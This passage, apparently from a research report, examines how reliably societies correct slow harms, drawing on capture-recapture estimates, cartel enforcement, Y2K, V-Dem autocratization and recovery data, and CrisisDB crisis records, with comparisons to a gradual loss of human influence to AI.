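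The lists can overlap too much even if neither historian copied from the other. Suppose 50 of the 100 harms are conspicuous and 50 are obscure. The first historian finds 70 percent of the conspicuous ones and the second finds 50 percent, but each finds only 10 percent of the obscure ones. Their lists still contain 40 and 30 harms, but on average they share 18, nearly all of them conspicuous.

| 100 harms, lists of 40 and 30 | On both lists | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
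|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists, harms equally visible | 12 | 100 | 42 | 42 |
| Second historian borrows from the first | 20 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Half of the harms conspicuous | 18 | 67 | 15 | 48 |

Other mistakes inflate the total. If one historian specialises in pollution and the other in working conditions, their lists might share only four harms, and the formula would give 300. The total also rises if they list the same harm under different names and fail to match the entries. But people who write about past harms tend to use the same archives and newspapers and read about the same famous cases. Too much overlap therefore seems more likely than too little, so an estimate of unseen harms from such lists is best treated as a minimum.

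The historians would also have to list harms without regard to outcome, so they could not use the Associated Press's successes or the European Environment Agency's missed warnings as their list.

### Cartels caught more than once

*A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011) applied capture–recapture to cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide a market. Ormosi treated firms as the animals and each year of enforcement by the European Commission as a round of trapping. Between 1985 and 2005 the Commission caught 492 firms in 110 cases, and caught 94 of those firms more than once.

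The repeat offenders contain the useful information. If the Commission catches a firm in one year, misses it the next and catches it again in the third, the model treats the middle year as one in which it could have caught the firm but did not. Let *p* be the chance of catching a firm in a given year, and let *φ* be the chance that a firm remains catchable from one year to the next. After the first capture, the probability of a miss followed by a second capture is

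*φ* × (1 − *p*) × *φ* × *p*.

Ormosi wrote a similar expression for every firm's history, let *p* vary from year to year, and found the values that made the whole record most probable. The chance of capture was below 20 percent in all but three years and often below 10 percent. Only 29 percent of firms remained catchable in the year after a capture, compared with 88 percent a year after that. The firms that dropped out may have closed, stopped colluding or learned to hide, and the data don't distinguish between these. Ormosi later extended the data to 2009 and 588 firms, and again estimated a detection rate below 20 percent.

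He regards these figures as upper bounds, because firms enter the data only when the Commission first catches them, and firms that it never catches are probably better at hiding. The model estimates the chance of being caught in a single year, so his summary that fewer than a fifth of cartels are discovered is easy to misread as a lifetime rate. A firm that faced a 15 percent chance each year for six years would have a 62 percent chance of being caught at some point. The same distinction matters for slow harms, which may go unnoticed in most years and still come to light eventually.

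### Wrongs that a society does not recognise

Regulators who look for fraud and cartels know what those harms are, but other harms persist, though visible, because the people who could end them see nothing wrong. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that modern Western societies are probably responsible for a moral catastrophe of this kind without knowing it. He uses the term for serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility, with slavery and the Holocaust as his main examples.

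He first argues by induction. Nearly every past society oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or birth, exploited foreigners, or tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible thought they were doing right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. People today are equally sure of their values, so they probably have blind spots too.

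His second argument needs no history. A society could be badly wrong about abortion, farm animals, prisons, foreign aid, war, its duties to future generations and much else. Suppose someone is 95 percent confident that each of 15 current practices is not a catastrophe. If the 15 judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46 percent,

so it is more likely than not that at least one is wrong. Williams thinks this is cautious. A full list would be longer than 15, and some errors exclude each other, since a country cannot punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded each other, the chance of at least one would be 15 × 5, or 75 percent. But errors can also go together. If all 15 practices depended on a single moral theory and were right or wrong along with it, the chance of at least one error would be only 5 percent. The argument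 therefore depends on how varied the possible mistakes are, and Williams's examples are varied enough to make a figure near 5 percent implausible.

Some philosophers reject the idea of an unrecognised wrong because they think there are no moral facts beyond what people believe. Others hold that morality excuses an innocent mistake. Williams replies that a sincere Nazi's life was still a moral disaster, and says he is writing mainly for people who believe in objective moral facts. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky describes a related objection from his readers that we have little reason to care how future generations judge us, because their views will differ from ours. This is a fair objection to treating later opinion as proof of an earlier wrong, but it has less force where the damage is plain on almost any moral view, as with slavery.

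The induction could also fail if the present differs from the past. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) identifies the assumption that the present resembles the past as the weaker premise, but adds that it would be arrogant to assume people now have morality right. Williams answers that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his parents grew up with racial segregation.

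The blog post objects more strongly to his remedies. Williams wants faster intellectual progress and more flexible institutions, so that societies can find and correct their errors sooner. But if people can be wrong in every direction, a flexible society might also adopt a terrible new idea quickly, and a rigid constitution can protect against that. This matters when counting corrections, because a society that changes course easily may start new harms as well as end old ones.

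Williams's arguments make it likely that unrecognised harms exist, but they can't show how many there are or what share of them societies will correct. His historical cases are a selected group, since he could cite only wrongs that later generations recognised, and he says that his survey of history is largely his own impression. Slaves knew that slavery was wrong before later generations recognised it, so an analyst has to specify whose recognition counts. Few of Williams's historical cases went unnoticed if the victims' knowledge is enough, but many went unnoticed for centuries if the people with the power to end the harm had to recognise it.

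### Corrections that left no record

The record also leaves out good outcomes. Suppose a dye factory slowly poisons a town's wells for 20 years, then closes because a cheaper dye comes onto the market. Nobody has traced the illness to the factory, so there is no campaign or law. The harm still ends, and if it ends soon enough, that counts as a correction even though nobody intended it. Changes in habit can do the same, as when people stop using a harmful cosmetic because it has gone out of fashion.

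Nobody seems to have counted the slow harms that ended by luck. If many did, slow harms are less dangerous than they look, as the optimist argues, but that doesn't show that societies are good at correcting them. Such luck is also least likely where market forces drive the harm, as Kulveit and colleagues expect them to do with AI.

Prevented harms are a larger gap, which economists have tried to measure for cartels. In *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi used evidence from periods and places where cartels were legal to estimate how much harm cartels would do without enforcement. Their best estimate is that enforcement deters two thirds of the potential harm. On cautious assumptions, it deters at least half, or seven times as much harm as the authorities detect.

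On the cautious figures, enforcement deters 50 of every 100 units of potential harm and the authorities detect about seven, leaving about 43 undetected. Someone who studied only the cartels that formed would find that the authorities detected 14 percent of the harm, but enforcement deterred or detected 57 percent once the cartels that never formed are included. A separate estimate by Davies and Ormosi likewise put detected harm at no more than a sixth of the potential total.

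Prevented harms belong in a correction rate if the count starts from the first serious warning, but not if it starts from the first damage, because they caused none. The first serious warning is the better starting point for comparison with AI. But if the analyst keeps only warnings that later evidence confirmed, prevented harms drop out, because a harm that people prevented completely never produces that evidence and so looks exactly like a false alarm.

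### The year-2000 bug

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the year-2000 computer bug. Programmers in the 1970s and 1980s had often stored years as two digits, so their software might read 2000 as 1900. Unlike the usual slow harm, this one had a known start date. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and the date passed with only minor faults. People still disagree about why there was so little trouble.

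The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the country had spent about $100 billion on the problem. It thought this was justified because the risks of doing nothing had been too serious for a smaller effort. Its members were not surprised that things went well in the United States, but they found the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". They suggested that other countries had done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, and had learned from those that started earlier.

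The economist John Quiggin had predicted that little would go wrong. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, he points out that schools, small businesses and whole countries that had done little to prepare also came through without serious trouble. He accepts that a few critical systems needed repair in advance, but thinks most organisations could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared. The Irish Times article *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* names Russia, China and small African nations as places that spent little and had few problems.

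A prevented harm usually has no comparison group, and these countries are a poor substitute for one. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* explains that software makers sent their repairs all over the world, so even organisations that made no preparations benefited. The spending figures are also unreliable. Sceptics contrasted Britain's £20 billion with Italy's £1.6 million, but Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reports that the Italian figure covered only the running costs of a co-ordinating body.

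Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compares Y2K spending to fire insurance and says that companies that did nothing were lucky. Insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down, but the comparison assumes that the risk was large enough to justify the premium, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The Senate committee's evidence partly supports both sides. Experts had expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machinery to fail, but tests in late 1999 pointed to about 0.001 percent, so that part of the alarm was greatly exaggerated. Faults did still occur in systems such as medical devices and a spy satellite system, and the committee thought nobody would ever know their full extent because companies and countries had no incentive to report them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to an international monitoring centre, although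 the committee considered many news reports of faults in those countries reliable.

Quiggin complains that hardly anyone published serious research on the costs and benefits of the Y2K repairs. Researchers could have set the clocks forward on unrepaired copies of a random sample of systems and recorded what broke. Without such a study, the fairest verdict is that some repairs prevented real damage and others were unnecessary, but we don't know how many of each there were.

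A few cases like this can change a correction rate noticeably. Suppose the two historians had also found 20 warnings about harms that never arrived. If all 20 were false alarms, the rate for noticed harms stays at 29 in 58, or 50 percent. If people had prevented all 20, it rises to 49 in 78, or 63 percent.

### How narrow the range can get

The effect of unnoticed harms on the rate can be written in one line. Let *d* be the share of harms that people noticed, *c* the share of noticed harms that they corrected, and *u* the share of unnoticed harms that ended anyway. Then

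overall correction rate = *d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *u*.

For the historians' 100 harms, the overall correction rate is 0.29 + 0.42 × *u*, which runs from 29 to 71 percent as *u* goes from zero to one. If nothing is known about *u*, the width of the range is 1 − *d*, and measuring *c* more carefully doesn't narrow it. If people noticed only a third of slow harms, as Dyck and colleagues estimate for corporate fraud, and corrected half of those, the rate would be between 17 and 83 percent. For the range to be only ten percentage points wide, people would need to have noticed 90 percent of all harms.

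Evidence about *u* would help more than another list of famous cases. Researchers could look for old harms that nobody noticed at the time, for instance by testing stored blood or soil for pollutants that weren't monitored then. If they found 20 such harms and five had ended before researchers found them, *u* would be about 25 percent and the overall rate about 40 percent. This estimate would favour harms that leave chemical traces over harms that don't, such as a loss of political influence. Historians would have to look for that loss in old surveys, petitions and court records, which governments and wealthy groups had more power to shape than the people who were losing influence.

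Better lists and samples cannot reveal harms that nobody could have found with any known method. If there were another 100 of those, the historians' range would widen from 29–71 percent to about 15–86 percent. Williams gives good reason to think that the number is above zero, but nobody can set an upper limit on it. Analysts can therefore bound the correction rate only for kinds of harm that people know how to detect, and they should say so when they publish their bounds. How much the missing harms matter for a loss of influence to AI depends partly on whether people have already noticed the loss.

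## Loss of political power: what a full count of cases shows

Of the classes compared earlier, loss of political power was the most similar to a loss of influence to AI, and researchers can count almost all of its cases. They use a fixed rule to identify autocratization episodes (sustained and substantial declines in a country's democratic institutions), whether or not the country recovered.

### How a decline enters the count

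The scores come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts (Nord, Altman and colleagues, *Democracy Report 2026*, 2026). Its Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and measures how free and fair elections are, whether elected officials actually hold power, how many adults can vote, and how freely people can speak, publish and organise.

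*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) used the index to find every decline and recovery between 1900 and 2022. A decline begins with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year, and it counts as an episode if the total loss reaches 0.10. The decline ends when the score rises by 0.03 in a single year or by 0.10 over five years, or when five years pass without a change of 0.01. If a recovery of at least 0.10 begins within five years of that end, the whole sequence counts as a turnaround.

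Nord and colleagues open with the example of Zambia. President Michael Sata, who took office in 2011, restricted assembly and speech. Democracy continued to decline under his successor, Edgar Lungu, until the opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema unexpectedly won the 2021 election. Nord and colleagues treat the decline and recovery as one process because the repression provoked the opposition that ended it. For most other countries, they infer the link between decline and recovery from timing alone.

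The rule misses some losses. A country that lost 0.009 a year for 20 years would lose 0.18 in total and never enter the count. North Korea and Eritrea have so little democracy that they can hardly lose any more. Slow declines can also enter the count late. Cambodia's small yearly losses since 2015 added up to an episode only when V-Dem added the data for 2025. V-Dem also recalculates all past scores every year, and experts who know how events turned out may rate the early years differently from experts who watched them happen.

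### How often countries reversed a decline

Nord and colleagues found 204 finished declines, of which 98, or 48 percent, became turnarounds. The share was 42 percent for declines that began before 1994 (66 of 158) and 70 percent for later ones (32 of 46). In 91 of the 98 turnarounds, the country's final score was no more than 0.10 below its original score. Those 91 cases are 93 percent of turnarounds but 45 percent of finished declines, and the second figure is the better correction rate if stopping the loss is not enough to correct the harm. The 0.10 margin is loose, since a country that fell from 0.60 to 0.20 and climbed back to 0.51 would count as restored.

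The version published in the journal *Democratization* in 2025 covers one more year and gives slightly higher rates. It reports 102 turnarounds, or "U-turns", which make up 52 percent of all episodes and 73 percent of those in the last 30 years. About 90 percent of the U-turns restored or improved the earlier level of democracy. Slides by Nord (2025) give a total of 198 episodes, down from 204 despite the added year, probably because V-Dem had revised its scores.

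Many of these countries were not democracies before the decline. The declines more relevant to AI are those in which people had real control over their government and lost it. Nord and Lindberg (2025) counted 99 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, and democracy broke down in roughly 80 percent of them. In 46 percent it broke down and then returned, and in another 11 percent, or nine cases, the country stopped the decline before a breakdown.

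Nine cases are 11 percent of about 84, not 99, so the percentages seem to leave out 15 democracies that were still declining but had not yet broken down. If none of those 15 ever recovers, the share restored after a breakdown drops from 46 to 39 percent.

### Declines that were still running

The count of 204 finished declines also leaves out 40 that were still under way in 2022. The table shows how much this matters, assuming that all 40 began in 1994 or later.

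| Treatment of the 40 running declines | Since 1900 | Since 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98 of 204 (48%) | 32 of 46 (70%) |
| Counted as never reversed | 98 of 244 (40%) | 32 of 86 (37%) |
| Counted as all reversed | 138 of 244 (57%) | 72 of 86 (84%) |

Nord and colleagues mention the 40 percent in a footnote but don't adjust the 70 percent figure in a similar way. They apply it to the 40 ongoing declines and suggest that about 28 could end in turnarounds if the trend continues. But the range since 1994 is 37 to 84 percent, and the low end is below the 42 percent for earlier declines, so the data to 2022 can't establish that reversal has become more common.

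Leaving out ongoing declines also biases the rate upwards, because V-Dem recognises a reversal sooner than a failure. Mauritius stopped declining in 2023, and an election in 2024 reversed the decline. Comoros stopped declining in 2020 and stayed at a low level. Both left V-Dem's list of ongoing declines in the same annual report, because a decline that levels off counts as finished only after the score has stayed flat for five years. At any cut-off date, the count therefore includes most of the recent reversals but is still missing many of the recent failures.

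Eleven countries left the list between the 2025 and 2026 reports. *Democracy Report 2026* describes four of them as good news: Mauritius, a full turnaround, and Gabon, Lebanon and South Korea, which are close to their earlier levels or to qualifying. Five others, including Bangladesh and Tanzania, had stalled at lower levels of democracy, while Sierra Leone and Sudan were close to the thresholds. Four out of 11 is 36 percent, about half the rate that Nord and colleagues projected. This is only a rough check, because 11 cases are few and some of the stalled countries may still recover in time to count.

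Russia and Türkiye are also off the list, because their governments finished building stable autocracies. A political scientist can reasonably call those episodes finished, but for a correction rate they are still uncorrected harms and belong with the censored cases.

### What the five-year rule leaves out

Nord and colleagues chose five years because most countries hold an election in that time. They admit that the choice is arbitrary, but argue that a recovery long after a decline has little to do with the decline. In Ghana, for example, Jerry Rawlings took power in a coup at the end of 1981 and ruled almost unopposed for a decade, so they do not count the democratization that began in 1992 as a reversal of the coup.

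That makes sense for a study of how resistance works, but someone who wants to know whether people ever regained control would count Ghana, and Chile after Pinochet, as late successes. The 48 percent figure is thus a rate of quick reversal, and the share of declines that countries eventually reversed must be higher.

An analyst who follows the rule records five corrections for Argentina, more than for almost any other country, but omits the only one that lasted. One of the five turnarounds, which ended in 1933, recovered only part of the loss, and each of the other four gave way to a new decline within two years. The military took over again in 1976 and left in 1983, after which Argentina remained a democracy for more than 40 years, although V-Dem has recorded a new decline there since 2023. This recovery does not count as a turnaround because it began six years after the decline ended, one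 year too late.

Argentina and Ecuador, with five turnarounds each, together account for a tenth of the total. A volatile country can add a success every decade, while a permanent loss of democracy is counted as a failure only once. Many cases also share a cause. In 1944, 13 countries were in a turnaround at once, largely because Germany and its allies had occupied them and were losing the war. The 98 turnarounds are therefore much weaker evidence than 98 independent cases would be.

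### Whether the recoveries lasted

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, argue that V-Dem's researchers are far too reassured by these figures. They point out that many of the countries never became democracies. Of the 68 turnarounds that brought a country back to roughly its earlier score, 36 began and ended below 0.5 on the index, the paper's threshold for democracy.

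V-Dem's own classification of regimes gives a similar result, with 48 of the 98 turnarounds ending in autocracy. But most of those countries had started as autocracies. If people in a half-free country lose some of their rights and win them back, they have corrected that loss, even though they still can't remove their rulers. The objection is a fair criticism of the word "democratic" in "democratic turnaround", but a weaker criticism of using the count to measure correction.

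Their second objection is more serious. They took the turnarounds that ended in democracy and checked whether each country then went five years without its score falling by more than 0.05. Before 1994, 81.8 percent passed. Afterwards, only Mali and Malawi did, or 10.5 percent. Both fell below the threshold for democracy in the sixth year, and Mali later had two coups.

The percentages do not match the case counts in the accepted manuscript, which gives 19 recoveries before 1994 and 21 after. No whole number out of 19 gives 81.8 percent, though nine out of 11 and 18 out of 22 do. The later figure, 10.5 percent, is two out of 19, but two out of 21 would be 9.5 percent. The total of 40 recoveries is also too high, because 36 of the 68 turnarounds stayed below the threshold throughout and two ended below it, leaving 30. Bianchi and colleagues may have added countries that ended up more democratic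 than they began. These discrepancies make the earlier figure hard to trust but barely change the later one, which is about 10 percent whether the denominator is 19 or 21.

The two periods differ partly in the kinds of recovery they contain. The early recoveries include Belgium, Denmark, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway, where democracy returned after foreign armies drove out an occupier. If 18 of the 22 early recoveries lasted, including these six, removing the six leaves 12 of 16, or 75 percent. So the occupations alone do not explain the drop.

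The test is strict about small losses. A country that rose from 0.30 to 0.70 and then fell to 0.64 would fail, although it had kept most of its gains and V-Dem wouldn't record a new decline until the loss reached 0.10. The test is also lenient about how long a correction must last, since five years is a short time, as the cases of Mali and Malawi show.

### The recoveries that were too recent to judge

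Bianchi and colleagues used data that ended in 2022. They note that five of the 21 later recoveries finished that year and can't be assessed, but they seem to have kept those five in the percentage, since two of the other 16 would be 12.5 percent. Nord and colleagues list four more recoveries that finished between 2018 and 2020, too late for anyone to know by 2022 whether they would last five years. If all nine are among the 21, the share that lasted could have been from 10 to 52 percent.

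By the end of 2025, the picture was clearer. The table gives each country's position in *Democracy Report 2026*.

| Country | Recovery ended | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | 2018 | Democracy, with its highest score ever |
| Guinea-Bissau | 2019 | Autocracy, declining |
| North Macedonia | 2019 | Borderline democracy, no current decline |
| Ukraine | 2020 | Autocracy, declining |
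| Ecuador | 2022 | Democracy, slipping back |
| Lesotho | 2022 | Democracy, still recovering |
| Maldives | 2022 | Borderline democracy, some losses since 2023 |
| Moldova | 2022 | Borderline democracy, declining |
| Zambia | 2022 | Autocracy, slipping back |

Six of the nine have lost ground. If the other three hold, five of the 21 later recoveries, or about 24 percent, will have lasted. Bianchi and colleagues therefore overstated their case by counting unfinished recoveries as failures, but later events have mostly gone as they expected.

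Sri Lanka shows that a society can relapse once without losing the ability to correct itself. Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 by promising to limit its powers, but in 2018 he tried to replace the prime minister with the former strongman Mahinda Rajapaksa. Rajapaksa's brother Gotabaya won the next presidential election. Protests drove Gotabaya from office in 2022, and the country has since become more democratic than at any time on record.

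V-Dem's researchers have moved somewhat closer to their critics' position. *Democracy Report 2026* cites the article in a footnote without disputing it. The report now uses Zambia, the leading example of a turnaround two years earlier, to illustrate "how fragile U-turns can be", because Hichilema's government is itself undoing rights and institutions. It also calls the recoveries in Tunisia and Benin "technical". Tunisia's score rose after President Kais Saied seized extra powers in 2021 only because he held elections again, and most parties boycotted them.

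### Why recoveries fail

Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 30 cases since 1990 and drew three explanations from them. One is that a defeated government leaves its allies and laws in place. In Poland, the Law and Justice party filled the constitutional court with loyalists after it won power in 2015. When it lost its majority in 2023, the court and a president allied with the party obstructed the new government's reforms. The new government could follow the rules and move slowly, or break them to remove the loyalists, which would weaken the rule of law further.

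New leaders may also prefer to keep the powers they inherit. An opposition coalition usually includes people who want democracy and people who mainly want office, and once in government, both groups have reasons to keep powers that help them stay there. The third explanation is that outside support has weakened, as Western governments have cut democracy aid and authoritarian powers have offered other sources of money and backing.

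The examples make all three explanations plausible but are a weak test of them. Nearly all the recoveries since 1994 failed under the five-year rule, which leaves hardly any lasting ones for comparison. Stronger evidence would have to show that loyalist courts and self-interested coalitions were less common in the countries that kept their gains. Poland was still recovering at the end of 2025, according to V-Dem.

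### Why 70 percent and 10.5 percent cannot be multiplied

It is tempting to multiply the two headline rates and conclude that about 7 percent of declines since 1994 ended in a lasting recovery. The formula behind this is sound:

P(reversed and lasting) = P(reversed) × P(lasting | reversed).

But the second term has to describe the same cases that the first term counts as reversed. Nord and colleagues found 32 turnarounds among declines that began in 1994 or later, including some in countries that were autocracies throughout. Bianchi and colleagues tested only the recoveries that ended in democracy, of which there were at most 21, so they left out at least 11 of the 32. An autocracy that regained its earlier, limited freedoms and kept them for 20 years would count as a success in the 70 percent but would be left out of the calculation of the 10.5 percent.

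Unfinished cases also distort both rates. Leaving out 40 declines still under way makes the 70 percent too high, while counting recent recoveries as failures makes the 10.5 percent too low. These errors may or may not roughly cancel out. The two teams also used different thresholds. Bianchi and colleagues count a fall of 0.06 as a failed recovery, but Nord and colleagues treat it as too small to be a new decline.

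A researcher could make a sound estimate by using V-Dem's yearly scores to identify every democracy that began to decline between 1994 and 2005, tracking each one for 20 years, and recording how many regained their earlier score and how many of those kept it. This would give a true rate of lasting correction, though for only a few dozen countries.

### How far the class fits a loss of influence to AI

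The class mixes slow losses with sudden ones, including foreign invasions and military coups such as Turkey's in 1980. A slow harm has no single event of this kind. The decline lasted only 2.9 years in the average turnaround. Nord and colleagues suggest that a short coup is relatively easy to undo because the suspended parliament and courts can resume work, whereas a government that takes institutions apart gradually leaves less to restore.

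Their data offer some support. In the seven turnarounds where the country ended up well below its original score, the decline had lasted 5.6 years on average. But those countries had also fallen further, by an average of 0.42 compared with 0.24 for all turnarounds, so the depth of a decline may matter more than its speed. The slowest declines may not appear among the turnarounds. India's began in 2008 and Serbia's in 2009, and both were still under way at the end of 2025.

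Countries also had help from abroad, which a worldwide loss of influence would rule out. The published version of the study treats international intervention as one of three types of turnaround, and Nord and Lindberg list foreign pressure among the factors that seem to have helped many countries recover. If Bianchi and colleagues are right that support has declined, the weaker record since 1994 may already reflect a partial loss of this help.

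Most important, the rulers in these cases still needed people to work, fight and pay taxes. Nord and Lindberg attribute many recoveries to mass protest by a united opposition, working with civic groups and judges, often around an election. Such protest would put less pressure on rulers if AI meant they no longer needed the protesters. No country in V-Dem's data has been through that change, so even a perfect count of past declines would cover only people who had more leverage than people might have after it.

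These differences suggest that a loss of influence to AI would be harder to reverse than the average autocratization episode. It could be easier in one respect, because an autocrat works deliberately to prevent a recovery, by jailing opponents and rewriting election laws, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that could happen without anyone intending it. Societies might then face less organised resistance to a remedy, at least until some companies or governments had gained enough from the change to defend it. But the usual remedy of removing the ruler, as Zambians did when they voted Lungu out, would not work for a loss of influence spread across thousands of firms and agencies.

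## Collapsed societies and failures that leave no observers

V-Dem's researchers can count lost democracies because almost every country that lost one still exists, with newspapers and election results to consult and experts to score it. More complete failures are harder to count. A society can end and leave little but ruins. A people can survive a loss but leave few documents about it, so historians depend on what the winners wrote. Some disasters would leave nobody to study them.

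### Ruins and other people's diaries

The Hohokam farmed the desert of what is now Arizona for about a thousand years. *Crisis Consequences*, a file of past crises from the historical databank Seshat, dates their collapse to between 1350 and 1450. Seshat's researchers infer from abandoned settlements that the population fell and the society broke up. The file has 21 entries for each crisis, covering events such as civil war and reforms such as a wider right to vote. For the Hohokam, 17 of the 21 are coded as suspected unknowns. Nobody can say whether people rebelled, or whether their leaders tried a remedy that failed. None of the 21 entries has that code for the end of China's Western Han dynasty in AD 9, which is far better documented.

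The Khoikhoi, who herded cattle and sheep near the Cape of Good Hope, survived but lost their land over several generations. The Dutch East India Company built a supply station at the Cape in 1652, and settlers soon began to farm the pastures. The Khoikhoi fought back in 1659 but did not recover the land. Over the next century and a half, settlement, war and smallpox destroyed most of their independent communities, and many of the survivors worked on settlers' farms. The Khoikhoi had no written language, so historians rely heavily on the Company's papers. They asked whether they would be allowed to take land in Holland in the same way, and this argument survives because the Company's commander, Jan van Riebeeck, recorded it in his journal, although he rejected it. Most of what the Khoikhoi said among themselves about keeping their land is lost, including accounts of any local successes.

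### How 168 crises ended

Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, wanted to avoid arguing from a few famous collapses such as Rome's, so they built the Crisis Database (CrisisDB), which describes 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age in a uniform way. FJehn (2024), summarizing an earlier draft in *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?*, writes that a crisis means a period when unrest, failing institutions or instability seemed to be rising compared with the previous 50 years or so. This definition includes crises that came to little, so the team did not select only disasters.

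Many of these crises began as slow harms. Several of the researchers favour a theory in which wages fall behind for decades, a growing number of rich people compete for a fixed number of high offices, and the state runs short of money. Eventually a riot, a famine or an assassination sets off open conflict.

The team coded which of 15 bad consequences, including epidemics, civil war and the killing of a ruler, occurred in each crisis, and used the total to measure severity. They coded reforms separately. The consequences were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some lasted less than a year and others more than 200.

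How often societies failed depends on what counts as failure. Peter Turchin, the member of the larger CrisisDB team best known to the public, published earlier figures in his book *End Times*. Salon's *Hope in "End Times"* (2023) reports that he had about 300 cases, with good data on about 100, and that only about one society in five escaped. Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025), a less authoritative source, repeats some of these figures and adds how often the state itself ended.

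| Outcome | Share of crises | Cases behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revolution, civil war or both | About 75% | About 100 |
| End of the state through conquest or break-up | About 60% | Probably the same 100 |
| Civil war | About 50% | 168 |
| Some kind of collapse | About 5% | 168 |

Most crises in the data ended badly, but societies hardly ever collapsed, so the data can support either a pessimistic or an optimistic reading.

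Most crises in CrisisDB led to no reforms, and severe crises led to no more reform than mild ones. Reforms followed 65 percent of the crises that included a revolution and 23 percent of the others. These findings give little support to the idea that people respond once a harm becomes bad enough, although the reforms in CrisisDB, such as public welfare programmes, are not always remedies for whatever caused the crisis.

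### Which societies the data leave out

The team began with 250 cases and dropped 82 because they had too little information. About eight of the remaining 168, or 5 percent, ended in collapse. If none of the dropped cases did, the collapse rate for all 250 is 3 percent, and if all of them did, it is 36 percent. The true figure is probably much nearer the low end, but societies that collapsed seem more likely than others to leave poor records, so 5 percent may be too low. FJehn also notes that the sample leans towards recent centuries, which have better sources.

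Even the cases that the team kept have missing data. Of the 15 bad consequences, three are marked as present or probably present in the Hohokam file: population decline, collapse and fragmentation. Three are also marked in the Western Han file: an uprising, an assassination and elites who lost their rank. If an analyst counted only these, the disappearance of a society and a seizure of the throne would both score three out of 15. The Hohokam score could be as high as 14 if all the unknown consequences occurred.

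Mild crises are also missing from the record, which tends to make past societies look less resilient than they were. Ancient troubles that came to nothing rarely left a trace, so the ones historians know about are probably worse than average. In *Crises Averted*, Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) mention rival ruling families in the Medang kingdom of eighth-century Indonesia, whose conflict stayed largely peaceful. Many historians do not treat such periods as crises.

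*Crises Averted* examines four societies that avoided the worst: early republican Rome, England in the early nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States in the Progressive Era. The researchers chose them because they had turned out well and call them outliers, so they have the usual limits of a sample of successes. *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief that draws on these cases, advises governments to build up their bureaucracies. In the 168 cases, however, states with more complex administrations tended to reform less, which the four successes alone would not have shown. The two findings can both hold, since a state may need officials to carry out a reform and still have so many that reform becomes difficult.

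The Roman case does show a mechanism for correcting harms. In 494 BC, ordinary Romans burdened by debt, rent and military service withdrew to a hill outside the city. Over the next two centuries, the ruling families abolished debt bondage, redistributed some land and gave the commoners political offices and a say in making laws. They did so partly because they needed the commoners to fight and grow food, the leverage Kulveit and colleagues fear AI would remove. The settlement held for more than a century after the last major reform in 287 BC. Then the same grievances returned, a group of senators murdered the reformer Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BC, and Rome had about a hundred years of intermittent civil war.

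Part of this success depended on harming other peoples. Rome eased the pressure at home by settling citizens on land it had conquered from its neighbours. Britain gave more of its people the vote and protected its workers while it continued to treat indigenous peoples in Canada, India and elsewhere harshly. CrisisDB counts independent political units, so it records Britain's reforms as a crisis averted but has no separate entries where the losses of peoples under British rule could count as failures.

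### Whether states weaken with age

A long record of corrections would be a poor guide to the future if societies became worse at recovering as they aged. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states*, using survival methods common in medical research. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that they analysed 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and checked the result against 291 societies in the Seshat database. In both sets, a state's risk of ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that the risk did not change with age.

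Scheffer and colleagues interpret the rise as a loss of resilience, and suggest environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity as possible causes. They also have evidence from the Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest, who went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time. The evidence from CrisisDB is weak, since crises in the second half of a state's life were only slightly more severe.

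Missing records could produce some of the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 states each have a 25 percent chance of ending in any half-century, whatever their age. In the first 50 years, 250 of them end, but 150 of those leave no trace. Historians then know of 850 states, of which 100, or 12 percent, ended in their first 50 years. In the next half-century they see the true rate of 25 percent and conclude that the risk doubled. But for missing records to explain a rise over two centuries, states that lasted 100 or 150 years would also have to leave no trace fairly often, which seems less likely.

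A high risk of a state ending is not the same as a high risk of an uncorrected harm. Kemp and an assistant compiled the list from which the 324 states come, taking start and end dates from common expert opinion and giving a range where experts disagreed (Kemp, 2024, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*). The endings they counted include complete collapses, a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, and Rome's change from republic to empire. Some of these endings left most people better off, because the state had been taking so much from them.

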